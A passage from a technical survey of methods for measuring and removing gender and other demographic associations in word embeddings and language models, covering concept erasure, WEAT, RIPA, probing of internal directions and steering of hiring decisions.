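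*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) used LEACE to remove gender from vectors of biographies, taken from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. A small neural network trained afterwards still identified gender 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for guessing. Also removing the two directions in which the groups' covariances differed most reduced this accuracy to 68.7%, so the difference in covariance explains only part of the gender information that LEACE left behind.

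Their own method trains a neural network to predict gender, moves each vector in the direction that most weakens the prediction, and repeats this many times with new networks. To avoid damaging other information, it moves vectors only along directions in which nearby natural vectors vary. Combined with LEACE and the covariance step, it brought the accuracy of gender prediction to within half a point of guessing in 12 of the 13 models, while reducing profession accuracy by no more than five points. A comparable version without the restriction on movement did much worse. The method takes about eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor, while LEACE takes under four seconds.

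Results exactly at chance warrant caution. Avitan and colleagues evaluated every step on the test data and reported the one with accuracy closest to chance, which favours methods with many steps. The probe can also miss information. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, gender accuracy was 53.9% after LEACE but 60.6% after the additional covariance step. Discarding more information can't make gender easier for an ideal probe to predict, so the first probe must have missed some of the gender information left after LEACE. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracies are for one fixed probe and don't guarantee that the information is gone.

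Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to provide a guarantee. An encoder turns each vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the gender label c. Training minimises

L = (average squared reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(z, c)

HSIC is a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when two variables are independent. Because the decoder receives the gender label c separately, the encoder can discard gender without making reconstruction worse. If reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output z is independent of c, it is provable that no classifier of any kind can recover gender from z and that z keeps as much of the remaining information as possible.

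In practice, training meets neither condition exactly. On BERT's vectors, the method reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56%, near guessing, while keeping the accuracy of predicting profession at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when its training also used the profession labels. On vectors from a Llama model, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy remained at 63%.

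The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender and occupation are not independent. Take the nurses and surgeons from before, 100 of each, with 90 women among the nurses and 15 among the surgeons. About 86% of the women are nurses, but only 11% of the men are. If z is independent of gender, any program that predicts occupation from z must label the same proportion of women and men as nurses, so its accuracy can be at most 64%, however good the erasure method. Real collections have many occupations with a more even gender balance, so the loss is smaller. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that small violations of independence caused only small losses.

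### Local and global directions

A concept can also have a slightly different direction in each part of the space. Avitan and colleagues compared one global direction with local directions estimated around individual vectors. For sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, the angles between the global and local directions were large, which suggests a curved structure. They used gender as the linear baseline. After the linear steps of their method, accuracy in predicting sycophancy was within half a point of guessing, while accuracy in predicting gender was still almost 15 points above it. These angles are therefore not a reliable guide to how hard a concept is to remove.

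For gender, a simple version of the test computes the difference in means within each occupation and takes its cosine with the overall difference. But small samples give noisy directions, and noise alone lowers the cosine. One can measure the noise by splitting the nurses' biographies randomly in half and computing a gender direction from each half. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, each would have a cosine of only about 0.71 with a precisely estimated global direction, even if the true direction were the same for nurses as for everyone else. Only a cosine clearly below 0.71 is evidence that gender has a different direction among nurses.

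## Measuring associations in word embeddings

Once a concept direction has passed these tests, the simplest way to measure a word's association with the concept is to project its vector onto the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for occupations, using the direction from "he" to "she". The occupations furthest towards "she" are, in order, homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. Those furthest towards "he" are maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain.

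The ranking of occupations correlates at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes and at 0.81 with the ranking in a GloVe embedding. Both are rank correlations, which would stay the same if every association were half as strong, so they don't measure the strength of the associations.

Researchers can also use a direction to find pairs of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for pairs of words at most 60 degrees apart whose difference points in nearly the same direction as she − he. The results include sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon as well as queen–king. Of 150 such pairs, 29 were judged to reflect a stereotype by at least half of the crowd workers, and 72 were judged appropriate by at least half. The search is useful for finding associations worth investigating, but it is a poor way to count them because it always returns two different words, so it could never find that sewing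 has the same relation to women and men.

### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias summarises a whole list of words in one number. If N is a list of words that ought to be neutral and g is the gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues define it as

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) · Σ_{w in N} |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the result is the average absolute value of the cosines. With c = 0, any word with a nonzero cosine counts as fully biased. For the 327 occupation words and c = 1, the result is 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component.

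That figure should be compared with a baseline, because taking absolute values stops opposite leans from cancelling, so any direction will give a positive result. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The spread of cosines in the Google News embedding suggests about 120 effective dimensions, which would raise the average to about 0.07. So 0.08 by itself is weak evidence that the leans are meaningful, and the correlation with crowd ratings is much better evidence.

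Any fault in g also affects direct bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, simplified here, in which two gender pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). The pairs agree only on the first axis, but the first principal component, used as g, is the second axis, where the differences are larger. A word at (0, 1) is equally similar to the two genders on average, yet its direct bias is 1, the maximum. A word at (1, 0) is more similar to the same gender in both pairs, but its direct bias is 0. Similarly, with 25 gender pairs in BERT, the first component mostly reflected two pairs that differed from all the others.

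Indirect bias concerns the similarity of two words that are both supposed to be neutral. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the gender component from both words, scale the remainders w_⊥ and v_⊥ back to length 1, and compute how much the similarity has changed:

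β(w, v) = [ w·v − (w_⊥·v_⊥) / (‖w_⊥‖ ‖v_⊥‖) ] / (w·v)

Suppose two words of length 1 have an inner product of 0.2 and components of 0.3 and 0.4 in the direction of "she". Gender contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the inner product. This leaves 0.08, or about 0.09 after rescaling the remaining vectors to length 1, so gender accounts for about 54% of the similarity. Gender's share of the similarity to "softball" is 67% for "receptionist", 35% for "waitress", 20% for "bookkeeper" and −1% for "pitcher", which has an obvious connection to softball. Its share of the similarity to "football" is 42% for "maestro" and 2% for "footballer".

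As the −1% shows, β is not strictly a share. If the inner product in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.2, β would be 123%. The measure is therefore unreliable for words that are not very similar. It also captures only the gender information along g, and Gonen and Goldberg found that plenty remains after g is removed.

### From reaction times to cosines

A different line of work starts from a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. It measures people's associations by timing them as they sort words into categories with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. Another round reverses the pairing. People who find flowers more pleasant than insects are faster in the first round, and the difference in speed measures the strength of the association. With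 32 participants, the effect for flowers and insects was 1.35 standard deviations.

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted this design to word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses four lists: two sets of target words, X and Y, such as mathematics and the arts, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female terms. Each target word gets a score:

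s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic is the difference between the total scores of the two target sets:

S = Σ_{x in X} s(x, A, B) − Σ_{y in Y} s(y, A, B)

The effect size divides the difference between the average scores by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / SD of s over X and Y

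For the p-value, a program pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often S is larger than for the real division. When there are too many divisions to try them all, it takes a random sample. (The paper's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words.)

Suppose "engineer" and "mechanic" score 0.06 and 0.04, and "nurse" and "librarian" score −0.05 and −0.03, where a positive score means a stronger association with male words. The averages are 0.05 and −0.04, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0461, so d = 0.09/0.0461 = 1.95. There are only six ways to divide four words into a first and a second pair. The real division has the largest S of the six and should be counted among them, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. The effect size is nearly as large as it can be, but the evidence is weak.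 With eight words per set there are 12,870 divisions, so p can be as low as 0.00008.

### The founding results

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests with word lists from earlier studies, leaving out names that were too rare in the text. Their main embedding was a GloVe model trained on 840 billion words of web text, and they repeated the tests on the Google News embedding. In every row of the table, the first target is associated with the first attribute.

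| Targets | Attributes | Words per target set | IAT, d | GloVe, d | GloVe, p | Google News, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| Names from a study of hiring | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | – | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
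| The same names | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | – | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

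The GloVe embedding reproduced all the associations, and the Google News embedding reproduced all but the last. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that this test failed because it uses few words and the names are fairly rare in the news. In the hiring study, a field experiment, employers received CVs that were identical except for the names, and those with European American names received 50% more interview invitations. The embedding results are consistent with the theory that implicit associations contributed to that gap, but they cannot show what influenced the employers.

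The human and embedding columns can't be compared directly, because the IAT's standard deviation reflects variation in people's reaction times, while WEAT's reflects variation between words. The effect for career and family is 1.81 in GloVe and 0.72 in people, but this does not mean the embedding is more biased. Caliskan and colleagues liken an embedding to the average of everyone who wrote the text, so the differences between those people can't be observed.

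Some results also vary by chance between training runs. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe ten times on the same web text with the same settings. The effect for career and family stayed between 1.73 and 1.79, but the effect for mathematics and the arts ranged from 0.57 to 1.08. The p-value for mathematics and the arts ranged from 0.016 to 0.144, so a single training run could have given either a statistically significant result or a nonsignificant one.

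*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, two models that assign vectors to texts. The targets were 20 job postings with "agentic" wording, associated with assertiveness, and 20 with "communal" wording, associated with caring for others. The agentic postings were closer to male terms than the communal ones were, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The study also tested how chat models evaluate candidates, but it treats the WEAT results as only indirect support because the chat models are different from the embedding models.

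### What the effect size measures

A positive d means that X leans further towards A than Y does, but X may not lean towards A at all. If every agentic posting scored −0.01 and every communal posting −0.05, both groups would lean female and d would still be 2. *Linguistic Triggers* also plots each posting's own score, so readers can see which way each one leans.

An effect size of zero can be just as misleading because, as Schröder and colleagues point out, opposite biases within a set cancel. If one set contains "engineer" at 0.2 and "nurse" at −0.2, and the other contains "mechanic" at 0.2 and "librarian" at −0.2, the effect size d is 0 even though all four words are strongly biased.

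Researchers often interpret d by the conventions for Cohen's d, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These conventions don't fit WEAT. Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups, whereas WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words, which includes the gap between the groups. Schröder and colleagues prove that this limits d to the range from −2 to 2. An effect size of 1.5 in WEAT would be about 2.3 as a Cohen's d. Chance also produces large values when the lists are short. If we divide N target words into two equal sets at random, d has a standard deviation of

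2 / √(N − 1)

With eight words per set, the standard deviation of the effect size across random divisions of the target words is 0.52, so about one random division in eight gives an effect of at least 0.8 in either direction. With 25 words per set, the standard deviation is 0.29.

The effect size depends as much on how consistent the scores are within each group of words as on the gap between the groups. It reaches 2 only when all the words in X have one score and all the words in Y have another. Schröder and colleagues tested job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model, and found that one selection of titles separated stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly than another but had a lower effect size.

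An experiment with an artificial corpus illustrates both this problem and indirect bias. George and colleagues invented 20 adjectives and 20 nouns, made half of each feminine and half masculine, and added 32,000 sentences of the form "she/he is a [adjective] [noun]" to 3 million real ones. Each pairing of a feminine adjective with a feminine noun appeared 90 times with "she" and 10 times with "he", and the counts were reversed for masculine pairs. Each mixed pair appeared 30 times with each pronoun. Each invented word therefore occurred three times as often with its own pronoun as with the other.

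The WEAT effect size for the adjectives and ordinary gender words was 1.997, almost the maximum, although the ratio was only three to one. Words in the same group had identical statistics, so their scores hardly varied within each group. Even a ratio of thirty to one could not have produced a much larger effect size.

The effect for the invented adjectives and nouns, with no gender words in the test, was 1.998. Among sentences with "she", the kind of adjective did not affect how likely a feminine noun was to follow, and the same held for "he". The adjectives and nouns were connected only because both were connected to gender. But over all sentences, matching pairs appeared 100 times and mixed pairs 60 times, which was enough for training to link the adjectives to the nouns. Real words can also become associated this way. In a corpus where engineers are usually men and "handsome" usually describes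 men, "engineer" and "handsome" become associated even if nobody thinks engineers are especially handsome.

### Two objections to WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT systematically overestimates associations. Their first objection concerns frequency. The length of a word vector depends on how common the word is, and a cosine divides by this length. For a target word w and one attribute word on each side,

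s(w) = (1/‖w‖) · ( w·x/‖x‖ − w·y/‖y‖ )

Suppose w has an inner product of 2 with both x and y, which makes w unbiased under the conditions of their theorem about removing gender. If the lengths of w, x and y are 4, 5 and 4, the cosines are 0.100 and 0.125, and the WEAT score is −0.025. The score indicates a bias towards y only because x and y differ in length.

How much this matters depends on the test. Common gender pairs such as "man" and "woman" have similar frequencies, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not. WEAT also subtracts one target set's scores from the other's, so a lean that both sets share cancels out. The problem remains if one set is closer than the other to all the attribute words. For example, a second unbiased word with cosines of 0.200 and 0.250 scores −0.050, so the two words appear to differ.

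The second objection is that when each target set has one word, the effect size doesn't depend on how far apart the two words' scores are. Scores of 0.011 and 0.010 differ by 0.001 and have a standard deviation of 0.0005, so d = 2. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 also give d = 2. Unless the scores are equal, d is always 2 or −2 with the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words, and 1.41 or −1.41 with the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less.

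By choosing the attribute words, Ethayarajh and colleagues could make "door" come out as more male or more female than "curtain".

| Attribute words | Difference in scores | Effect size | p | Reported association of "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | More male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | More female |

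The reversal is real, but the p-values are weak evidence because two words can be divided into two sets of one in only two ways. The original formula counts divisions with a strictly larger S, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Counting the real division as well changes the possible values to 0.5 and 1, neither of which is significant.

Larger target sets partly address this objection, because an extreme effect size then requires many words to show the same pattern, and the permutation test has enough divisions to be informative. But someone could still try several attribute lists and report only the most convenient one. The best protection is to fix the lists in advance or report the results for every reasonable list.

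### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association, or RIPA. If b is a unit vector in the direction of a concept, then

RIPA(w) = w·b

With several word pairs, b is the first principal component of their differences. The calculation is the same as the projection at the start of this section, except that w keeps its original length. WEAT's word score is also a projection. If â and b̂ are the averages of the two attribute sets after scaling every vector to length 1, Schröder and colleagues show that

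s(w, A, B) = ‖â − b̂‖ · cos(w, â − b̂)

The three measures therefore differ mainly in which vector lengths they depend on. The ordinary projection depends on none, RIPA depends on the length of the word vector, and WEAT's word score depends on the length of the difference between the attribute averages. The last length varies between models, so a score of 0.05 in two models does not necessarily mean equally strong associations.

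The measure keeps the length of w because this connects it to the text. Take a single pair x, y, such as "man" and "woman", so that b = (x − y)/‖x − y‖, and let x_c and y_c be their context vectors. The derivation for skip-gram has four steps.

1. By definition, RIPA(w) = (w·x − w·y) / ‖x − y‖.

2. Assume that every context vector is λ times the corresponding word vector. Then w·x = w·x_c/λ, and likewise for y.

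3. Assume that the training has factorised the table exactly, so that w·x_c = PMI(w, x) − log k. The constant cancels in the subtraction, and so does the overall probability of w, which leaves

w·x − w·y = (1/λ) · log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ]

4. Ethayarajh and colleagues had shown in earlier work that, under the same assumptions, ‖x − y‖² = (−csPMI(x, y) + α)/λ, where csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) and α is a constant of the model. Substituting this gives

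RIPA(w) = [ 1 / √( λ (−csPMI(x, y) + α) ) ] · log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ]

Here p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. RIPA is the logarithm of how much more likely w is near "man" than near "woman", multiplied by a factor that is the same for every word. In practice λ is about 1 and α about −1. If csPMI for the pair were −10, the factor would be 1/√9, or one third. A word three times as likely near "woman" as near "man" would then have a RIPA of −(log 3)/3, or about −0.37. The right-hand side depends only on counts from the text, so the same association can be measured in the corpus and in the vectors.

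For GloVe, the formula also contains the two constants learned for x and y. If these equal the logarithms of the words' counts, as some researchers have conjectured, the result is the same as for skip-gram.

The theorem about removing gender makes the same assumptions, and real embeddings satisfy them only approximately. With more than one pair, the formula is exact only if all the pairs have the same difference vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue from this that replacing man–woman with king–queen would make a negligible difference. But the difference vectors of real pairs are not parallel, and Zhang and colleagues found that RIPA associated "surgeon" with different genders depending on the pair. RIPA is easier to interpret than WEAT, but researchers still have to check several pairs.

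RIPA has no significance test because word vectors do not record the co-occurrence counts needed to judge whether an association is due to chance. Suppose one word occurs 3 times near "woman" and once near "man", and another occurs 3,000 times near "woman" and 1,000 times near "man". If "woman" and "man" are equally common, both words have a ratio of three to one and the same ideal RIPA, but only the first ratio could easily be chance. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore call WEAT's notion of significance disingenuous.

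That seems too harsh, because WEAT's permutation test is useful for a different purpose. It tests whether the target words' scores line up with their division into two sets better than with a random division. It does not test whether the text contains enough evidence for any particular word. To find that out, one could retrain the embedding on random samples of the documents and see how much the RIPA varies.

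### Uncertainty that averages hide

WEAT averages each target word's cosines before testing. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) argues that this creates false confidence. Very different sets of cosines can have the same average, and averages vary less than the values they come from. Since WEAT divides by the spread of the averages, the effect size can be large even when the two groups' cosines overlap almost completely.

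Longer attribute lists can increase the effect size even when the association is the same. Suppose individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, as Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found for neutral words, and the true difference between the two target groups' scores is 0.04. If the rest of the variation is random, eight attribute words per side would give an effect size of about 0.9. With 32 per side, the effect size would be about 1.4 because the averages would be more precise.

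Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also examined one simulated sample that contained no real association, chosen for its unusually large effect size of 1.27. For one of the two attribute lists, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average cosine between the groups was 0.005 to 0.061. Few readers would expect that the difference might be so small given an effect size of 1.27.

Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model that keeps all the cosines. For each target word, it estimates the average distance to the attributes stereotypically associated with that word, to those associated with another group, and to two control lists, one of neutral words and one of non-stereotypical words about people. The averages for individual words come from a shared distribution, so the model estimates both the general pattern and each word's departure from it. In the Google News and GloVe embeddings,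 gender words such as "he" and "mother" were about as far from the jobs stereotypical of their own gender as from those stereotypical of the other, and were much closer to both than to neutral words.

Control lists matter because words can be close for reasons unrelated to gender. "She" may be close to "nurse" partly because both words refer to people, and a comparison with unrelated words would count that as gender bias. WEAT avoids this problem by comparing two attribute lists, provided that both are equally about people.

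The criticism of averaging is only partly convincing. Sixteen target words and 16 attribute words give 256 cosines, but these are not independent observations, because each word contributes to 16 of them. Treating target words as the units, as WEAT does, avoids exaggerating the amount of data. Checking whether intervals overlap is also a crude test, as Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak admit. The same gender words appear in both averages, so variation in how close they are to jobs in general widens both intervals without making the difference between the averages less certain.

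WEAT's p-value does not account for uncertainty about the attribute words. It treats "career" and "salary" as fixed, although other words for working life might have given a different result. One remedy is to resample both the target words and the attribute words. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) measures the gender associations of words for home, work and politics in embeddings of historical texts. For each year, it resamples the topic words and the gender words with replacement 1,000 times, recalculating the score each time. The spread of the scores shows how much the conclusion depends on a few influential words.

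### Uneven vector spaces

Cosines are also harder to interpret when the vectors in an embedding cluster in one region. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average cosine of 0.19 between random words in a 100-dimensional GloVe embedding and 0.06 in the Google News embedding. They corrected for this by whitening, the step in LEACE that gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction. They then repeated the ten tests on these two embeddings and five language models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

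In the static embeddings, the link between names and career or family words barely changed, falling from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in Google News. The result of the first test of names and pleasantness fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe and was no longer significant in either embedding. In Google News, the results for mathematics and science against the arts also stopped being significant.

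The evidence that whitening makes the results more accurate is stronger for GloVe than for Google News. After whitening, GloVe's cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, with the correlation rising from 0.48 to 0.59 on one standard test. For Google News, agreement fell slightly on that test and rose slightly on another. The Google News result for mathematics and the arts had a p-value of 0.027 in the original study, so even a modest change could raise it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Running the test with and without whitening is an easy check, and an association that appears in only one version deserves less confidence.

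### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Ranking words within one embedding | Depends on the seed words |
| Direct bias | Summarising a list, for example before and after removing gender | Loses the sign and needs a baseline of random directions |
| Indirect bias | Examining why two particular words are similar | Unstable when the words are not very similar |
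| WEAT | Testing a prediction about two groups of words | Effect size reflects consistency as well as strength |
| RIPA | Comparing a static embedding with its training text | Relies on an idealised account of training |
| Hierarchical model or resampling | Showing how far the result depends on the words | Intervals are wide when lists are short |

For gender and occupations, a researcher can use a projection or RIPA to answer most questions about individual jobs, such as whether "surgeon" leans male, and can check how stable the answer is by using several gender pairs. Correlating the scores with outside figures, such as the share of women in each job, also requires a score for each job.

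WEAT is better suited to questions about groups, such as whether technical jobs lean further towards men than caring jobs do. The difference in average cosine is worth reporting alongside d, since only the difference shows how large the gap is. A plot of the individual scores would show whether the two groups lean in opposite directions and whether one or two words account for most of the result.

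## Probing associations inside language models

WEAT and RIPA need one vector per word, which a language model has only in its input and output tables. Between those tables, every layer computes a new contextual vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Meta's small language model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 vectors. To measure an association, researchers must choose the layer, the token and the sentences, and each choice can change the result.

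Early layers mostly identify words, middle layers contain more abstract concepts, and the last layers predict the next word. Studies that look for a concept such as competence therefore tend to use a middle layer.

The choice of token determines which parts of the text can affect the vector. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from ELMo's vector for the occupation word alone, in sentences like "the engineer went back to her home". It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. ELMo processes text in both directions, so the vector for "engineer" contains information from "her". That information is about one particular engineer, so testing for a stereotype about engineers requires a sentence that doesn't indicate gender. In most current language models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so the vector for "engineer" would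 contain nothing from "her". Many researchers use the vector for the last token of the prompt, which can contain information from the whole prompt.

### Early tests with sentences

Researchers first tried to apply WEAT to these models by putting its words into sentences. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), fills templates to make sentences such as "This is a nurse" and compares the sentences' vectors. It found many significant associations, but the results also varied with wording in ways that made little sense. The paper suggested that the templates were less neutral than intended and warned that the results might not hold for other words and sentences.

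*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) found large differences between similar models. In 21 tests that combined race and gender, 71% of the results were significant for one version of BERT and 38% for a larger one. For two sizes of GPT-2, the figures were 29% and 10%. The tests can't show whether the models differ this much in bias or only respond differently to the templates.

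The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) replaces templates with real text. As *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes it, the test takes vectors for each word from 10,000 random sentences on Reddit, computes a WEAT effect size for many random selections, and combines them:

CES = Σ vᵢ ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ

The weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, one within the selection and one between selections. CEAT therefore shows how much the result depends on the sentences. But the vectors also reflect what the sentences say. If "nurse" often appears near "she" on Reddit, its vectors will be closer to female words partly for that reason, even in a model with no stereotype about nurses.

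*Mind Your Bias* (2022) compares these tests with one that measures how likely a model is to fill a blank in a sentence with one word or another. This test doesn't use vectors, so it doesn't require choosing a layer or token, but it can't detect associations that don't affect the model's output.

### A direction for expertise

More recent studies often build a direction for the concept that matters to a decision and test whether a person's gender or race moves the model's vectors along it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) does this for a user's expertise in six steps.

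1. Write two sets of sentences that mention no profession, one from experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and one from novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic").

2. Run them through the model, average the vectors over the tokens of each sentence, and subtract the novice average from the expert average. This difference in means, e, is the expertise direction.

3. Give the model a professional question followed by a sentence about the user, and project the vector h of the last token onto the direction. The expertise score is

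E = h · e/‖e‖

4. Change only the stated gender, race or income, and compare the scores.

5. Let the model answer, and measure the reading level of the answer with the average of two standard readability formulas. The assumption is that a model will write more complex text for a user it represents as an expert.

6. Steer the model by replacing h with h + αe, and check that its output changes as expected.

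The questions cover the 20 largest occupations in US labour statistics. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each, ranging from an apprentice's to those of someone with 20 years of experience. The sentence about the user can include the occupation, as in "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer", or leave it out. Fuentes and Mueller tested three small instruction-tuned models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They sampled five answers to each question, which gives 10,000 answers per demographic group.

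The score passed several basic checks. For nearly all occupations, it was higher when the user's profession matched the question than when the profession was in an unrelated field. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and in all but Gemma-2-2B, college graduates scored higher than people who had not attended college. Positive steering raised the reading level of the answers and negative steering lowered it.

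The score also varied with attributes that should be irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, users who described themselves as White or Black had higher expertise scores than Hispanic or Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income, Hispanic and Black users had high scores, and White men scored considerably lower than other groups, so the differences do not follow one familiar stereotype. The reading level of the answers varied with income in all three models, usually in favour of high-income users, but hardly varied with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests miss many of the associations inside these models.

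The evidence is weaker for gender than for race and income. Fuentes and Mueller say in the main text that the expertise score responds to both race and gender, but their caption for the figure showing these results says there are no significant differences for either. The caption may refer only to reading levels, since an appendix describes substantial differences in expertise scores between combinations of race and gender. But the clearest examples in the main text concern race and income, and according to the appendix, gender differences vary greatly by occupation and model.

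There is also less evidence about the internal scores than the number of answers (10,000) suggests. The model computes E before it starts to answer, so all five answers sampled for a question have the same score. The 2,000 questions for each group also use the same few phrasings, and a different way of stating that one is a woman might give a different result. The score is measured at the last token, the full stop after the sentence about the user, which comes directly after the demographic term when no occupation follows. Adding an occupation reduced the differences between groups in two of the models. This could be because relevant information outweighs irrelevant information, or because the demographic term is then further from the full stop.

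Reading level is also a limited measure of behaviour. The answers stop after 100 tokens, and a readability formula can't detect whether women receive more cautious career advice than men when the sentences are equally complex. Some of the gap between the differences inside the model and those visible in its answers may therefore come from the choice of output measure.

### Steering the hiring decision

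If e represents competence in general, it should also affect hiring. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job and asked for a yes or no. Each CV came in four versions, with names that suggest a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They steered at the last token with e, and also with a second direction built for the hiring task. The second direction is the average vector for prompts with a CV that suited the job minus the average for prompts with a CV from an unrelated field.

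| Hiring rate | Positive steering | No steering | Negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, expertise direction | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, expertise direction | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, expertise direction | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, hiring direction | 50.7% | 48.9% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hiring direction | 81.1% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, hiring direction | 100.0% | 95.3% | 2.7% |

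The effect on Gemma-2-2B was large and nearly symmetrical. In Gemma-2-9B, positive steering with the expertise direction did not change the hiring rate, while negative steering lowered it by about 26 points. The results for the hiring direction are partly due to how it was selected, because Fuentes and Mueller chose the layer and token position where adding it most increased the score for "Yes" relative to "No" on 20 of the IT CVs.

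Steering alone can mislead, as the results for Llama-3-8B show. Adding the expertise direction e raised the model's hiring rate, but without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16). Steering along e therefore changes the model's decisions even though ordinary variation along e does not explain them. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates scored only slightly higher, averaging 35.07 against 34.84 for rejected candidates in Gemma-2-2B.

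Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender in any of the models. According to Fuentes and Mueller's appendix, the expertise scores didn't differ significantly between the groups either. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the four groups' average scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. So although Fuentes and Mueller present hiring as another case where internal signals differ and behaviour does not, their evidence that internal differences exceed visible ones comes from the professional questions.

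The hiring test could also have missed a real difference. With 111 CVs per group, the 95% confidence intervals for Gemma-2-2B extend about nine points either way. Every CV appears under all four kinds of name, so a paired test that counts how often changing the name changes the decision would be more sensitive.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, worked with the directions themselves, for race and gender. They first showed that a model that appears unbiased in a simple test may show bias when the prompt includes more detail. All the models received instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates below 2 points. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, the gap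 in Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

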